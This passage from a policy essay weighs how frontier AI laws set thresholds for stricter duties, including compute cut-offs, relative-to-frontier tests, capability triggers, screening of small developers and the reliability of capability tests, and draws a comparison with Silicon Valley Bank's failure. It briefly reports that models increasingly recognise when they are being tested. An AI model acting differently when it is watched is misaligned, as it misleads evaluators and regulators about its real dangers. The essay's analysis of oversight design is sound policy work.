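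Some proposals would only allow thresholds to rise. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could raise its thresholds but not lower them, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. This reassures small companies and keeps the regulator's workload small. But the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability falls while the threshold rises. For example, a capability might first take 10^26 FLOP, with the requirement falling threefold a year. If the threshold had been raised to 10^27 after three years, a developer could use 270 times as much compute as the capability needs and stay outside the top tier.

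### Measuring against the best models

Kumar and Manning also describe a threshold that would adjust automatically every three months. The regulator would look up the largest training run so far, and extra duties would apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. They add that whether this is better than a fixed threshold depends partly on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

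A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run lets one company change other developers' duties. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is in the top tier. If one developer then completes a run of 10^28 FLOP, an identical model trained in the next quarter falls below the threshold. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

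Brundage and colleagues instead measure distance from the frontier in time and performance. Their January 2026 auditing paper, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, but it covers only models, not the systems that developers build around them, such as agents with tools. Brundage and colleagues use performance rather than compute or spending because performance is more directly related to risk.

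The paper acknowledges that such definitions can go wrong, and gives the example of pre-training compute, which became a less informative proxy as developers came to rely more on other methods. A time-based test also has a flaw. Very few systems might qualify if general progress slowed, because last year's best score would be close to this year's. If progress sped up, the tier would extend to models much weaker than the leaders.

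To cover models that are dangerous in only one field, Brundage and colleagues suggest adding thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would be enough to cover a model. Expert officials could quickly exempt models covered by mistake. The paper offers its definition mainly for research and policy discussion, and recommends that any version written into law be open to revision.

Under a relative test, a model can also leave the top tier while remaining just as dangerous. Suppose a developer releases the world's best model in January 2027. It scores 70 on a general benchmark and turns a software flaw into a working attack in six of ten attempts. The best benchmark score rises by ten points a year. One law uses the one-year relative test, and another has a capability trigger at five successful attacks in ten.

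| Date | Best score | Score needed under the relative test | Model's score | Successful attacks | Relative test | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 6 in 10 | Top tier | Top tier |
| January 2028 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 6 in 10 | Top tier | Top tier |
| July 2028 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 6 in 10 | Released | Top tier |

A start-up that built an identical model in July 2028 would never enter the top tier under the relative test, but the capability trigger would cover both models.

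It may be reasonable to stop supervising an older model if attackers already have better ones and software makers have fixed the flaws it can exploit, since supervision would then achieve little. But defenders may need more than a year to make those fixes, and fixing software does nothing about a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

A capability trigger has the opposite fault, because models may never leave the top tier. As the capability spreads, that tier could grow to hundreds of models, so a regulator would need a way to retire the trigger once the danger had passed. The arrival of similar models should not be enough to retire it. In the FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily get elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model. A developer could not claim the exclusion because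 a rival's model gives the same answers.

### Screening, designation and lasting duties

Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine, then use capability tests to decide which duties apply to their developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute most useful as a first filter. It notes that a threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden harmless models. If crossing the threshold only triggers testing, the burden on those models is limited to the test. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill worked roughly this way. The approach fails if a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold or if the tests miss its dangerous capabilities.

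The European Commission can also designate a particular model for the top tier because of its capabilities or reach, without relying on a general threshold. This helps with distilled models and others that a formula misses. But someone has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend the decision, preferably before the model spreads. Officials also have a reason to hesitate, because the developer of a harmless model will complain at once if it is designated, while nobody may notice if a dangerous model is left out.

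A law can also keep a developer's duties for a model in place after better models appear, because people may still use the older model and thieves may still want its weights. But supervised models accumulate. If 15 new models entered the tier each year and the duties for each lasted five years, the regulator would have 75 to supervise. To limit the work, a law could require a full reassessment only when a model changes, but keep incident reporting and security duties for as long as the developer offers the model. Even so, lasting duties don't cover a new, cheaper model with the same capability, and they achieve little for an open-weight model whose developer has shut down.

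### Whether a test result can carry legal weight

Of these devices, a capability trigger is tied most closely to the danger, but a law can rely on it only if the tests are good enough. The rescinded 2023 US executive order covered models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to create a biological weapon, even if the developer had added safeguards. The Institute for Law and AI points out that such capabilities are harder to determine objectively than a FLOP count. The order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until the Commerce Department could write technical criteria.

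Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by British and American government institutes found safety issues that developers then fixed. Tests are less reliable at showing that a danger is absent, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found.

Chance also affects test results. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack only once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a tester who made only five attempts would see no success 59 percent of the time. The tester would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

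Test results can also go out of date quickly. A test of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September, after further post-training. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold.

Outsiders can rarely check evaluators' work, because evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated with the developer, and public reports often omit critical details of the method. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues consider independent verification nearly impossible. Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, so they may soften their conclusions. This evidence shows ways that tests fail, but it doesn't provide an error rate that a legislature could use.

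A law can still use the tests if it treats positive and negative results differently. A working attack is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and another expert can try to reproduce it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent. A positive result could therefore trigger duties once the developer has had a chance to point out errors, while a negative result would only postpone the next test. This works better for hacking than for biology, where a high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen.

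The law also has to allow for better tests. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain that specific rules give companies certainty but become outdated quickly, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. They recommend starting mainly with principles and adding rules over time. For a capability trigger, the legislature could name the danger and let the regulator choose the tests and pass marks.

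### Who would test small developers' models

Specialist evaluators could not test every small developer's model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, has 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI, has 15 to 20. AISI is much larger, with funding of £66 million a year. Evaluators choose their work partly by the expected risk and partly by what they would learn, which favours the newest models. Developers behind the leaders have worked with evaluators less consistently, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

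Small developers would therefore have to do the first round themselves. A light screen could start with a short form for anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or who modifies a model already known to be dangerous. Developers would report how much compute they used, which model they started from, whether they trained on a larger model's answers, and whether their training data concentrated on biology or hacking. The 2023 executive order is a precedent for asking about training data, since it set a threshold of only 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

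Developers whose answers raised concern would run a standard set of automated tests supplied by the government. Tests of hacking ability could be cheap. AISI estimates that one network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 29 attempts would cost about $1,300. Officials could repeat the tests on a sample of models to catch false reports, and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train for them.

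Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which ten are dangerous. If the screen catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 harmless models, specialists receive about 59 models instead of 1,000. Roughly 50 of those are harmless, so a flag should lead only to a fuller test. The screen also misses one dangerous model, which is a reason to keep incident reporting and the power to designate models that pass.

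### What happened when US banking raised its threshold

US bank regulation offers a precedent for raising a threshold to spare smaller firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards from $100 billion. The Fed then sorted large banks into four categories. Silicon Valley Bank, which passed $100 billion in 2021, was in the lightest category. It failed in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities.

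The Federal Reserve (2023) found in a review published in April that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks, and that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or done enough about those they identified. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

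The regulation chapter of the Federal Reserve's review concludes that the 2018 law and the rules that followed weakened regulation of banks like SVB. The old rules would have required SVB to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In February 2023 it had only 83 percent of that amount, a shortfall of about $14 billion. The Fed would also have begun stress-testing SVB in 2020, but the new rules scheduled the first test for 2024, the year after the bank failed.

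The higher size threshold only partly explains why SVB was not subject to the full 30-day requirement. Before the changes, that requirement applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and SVB would have met the foreign exposure threshold. But the Fed acknowledges that SVB might have limited its size and foreign business to stay below the old thresholds.

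Officials still dispute how much the looser rules mattered. In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings of a second review, by the consulting firm Starling. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that Bowman said the 2018 law did not cause the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history, and the Fed did not release the full text. Even if Bowman is right about the delays, the old rules would have required SVB to hold billions more in liquid assets, though nobody can be sure that this would have stopped the run.

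SVB's failure caused damage that lawmakers had mainly expected from larger banks. Michael Barr, who led the first review, wrote that the contagion had systemic consequences that the Fed's tiers did not anticipate. The Fed could have imposed stricter standards on SVB even when the bank was below the new threshold, much as the European Commission can designate a model, but it chose lighter ones. A power to make exceptions therefore offers little protection if officials are reluctant to use it.

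The comparison with AI has limits. A bank's assets are a reasonable guide to how much harm its failure could do, but a small, cheap model can be as dangerous as a large one. Banks usually grow over years and report their accounts as they do, whereas a developer can add a dangerous capability in one round of fine-tuning. The Fed could calculate SVB's shortfall from an established formula, but AI regulators have no comparable measure of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas the authorities could close SVB and protect its depositors.

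Even below the threshold for stricter supervision, Silicon Valley Bank had examiners, capital requirements and regular reporting duties. US frontier laws require almost nothing of a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a badly placed AI threshold would leave far less protection in place than there was at the bank.
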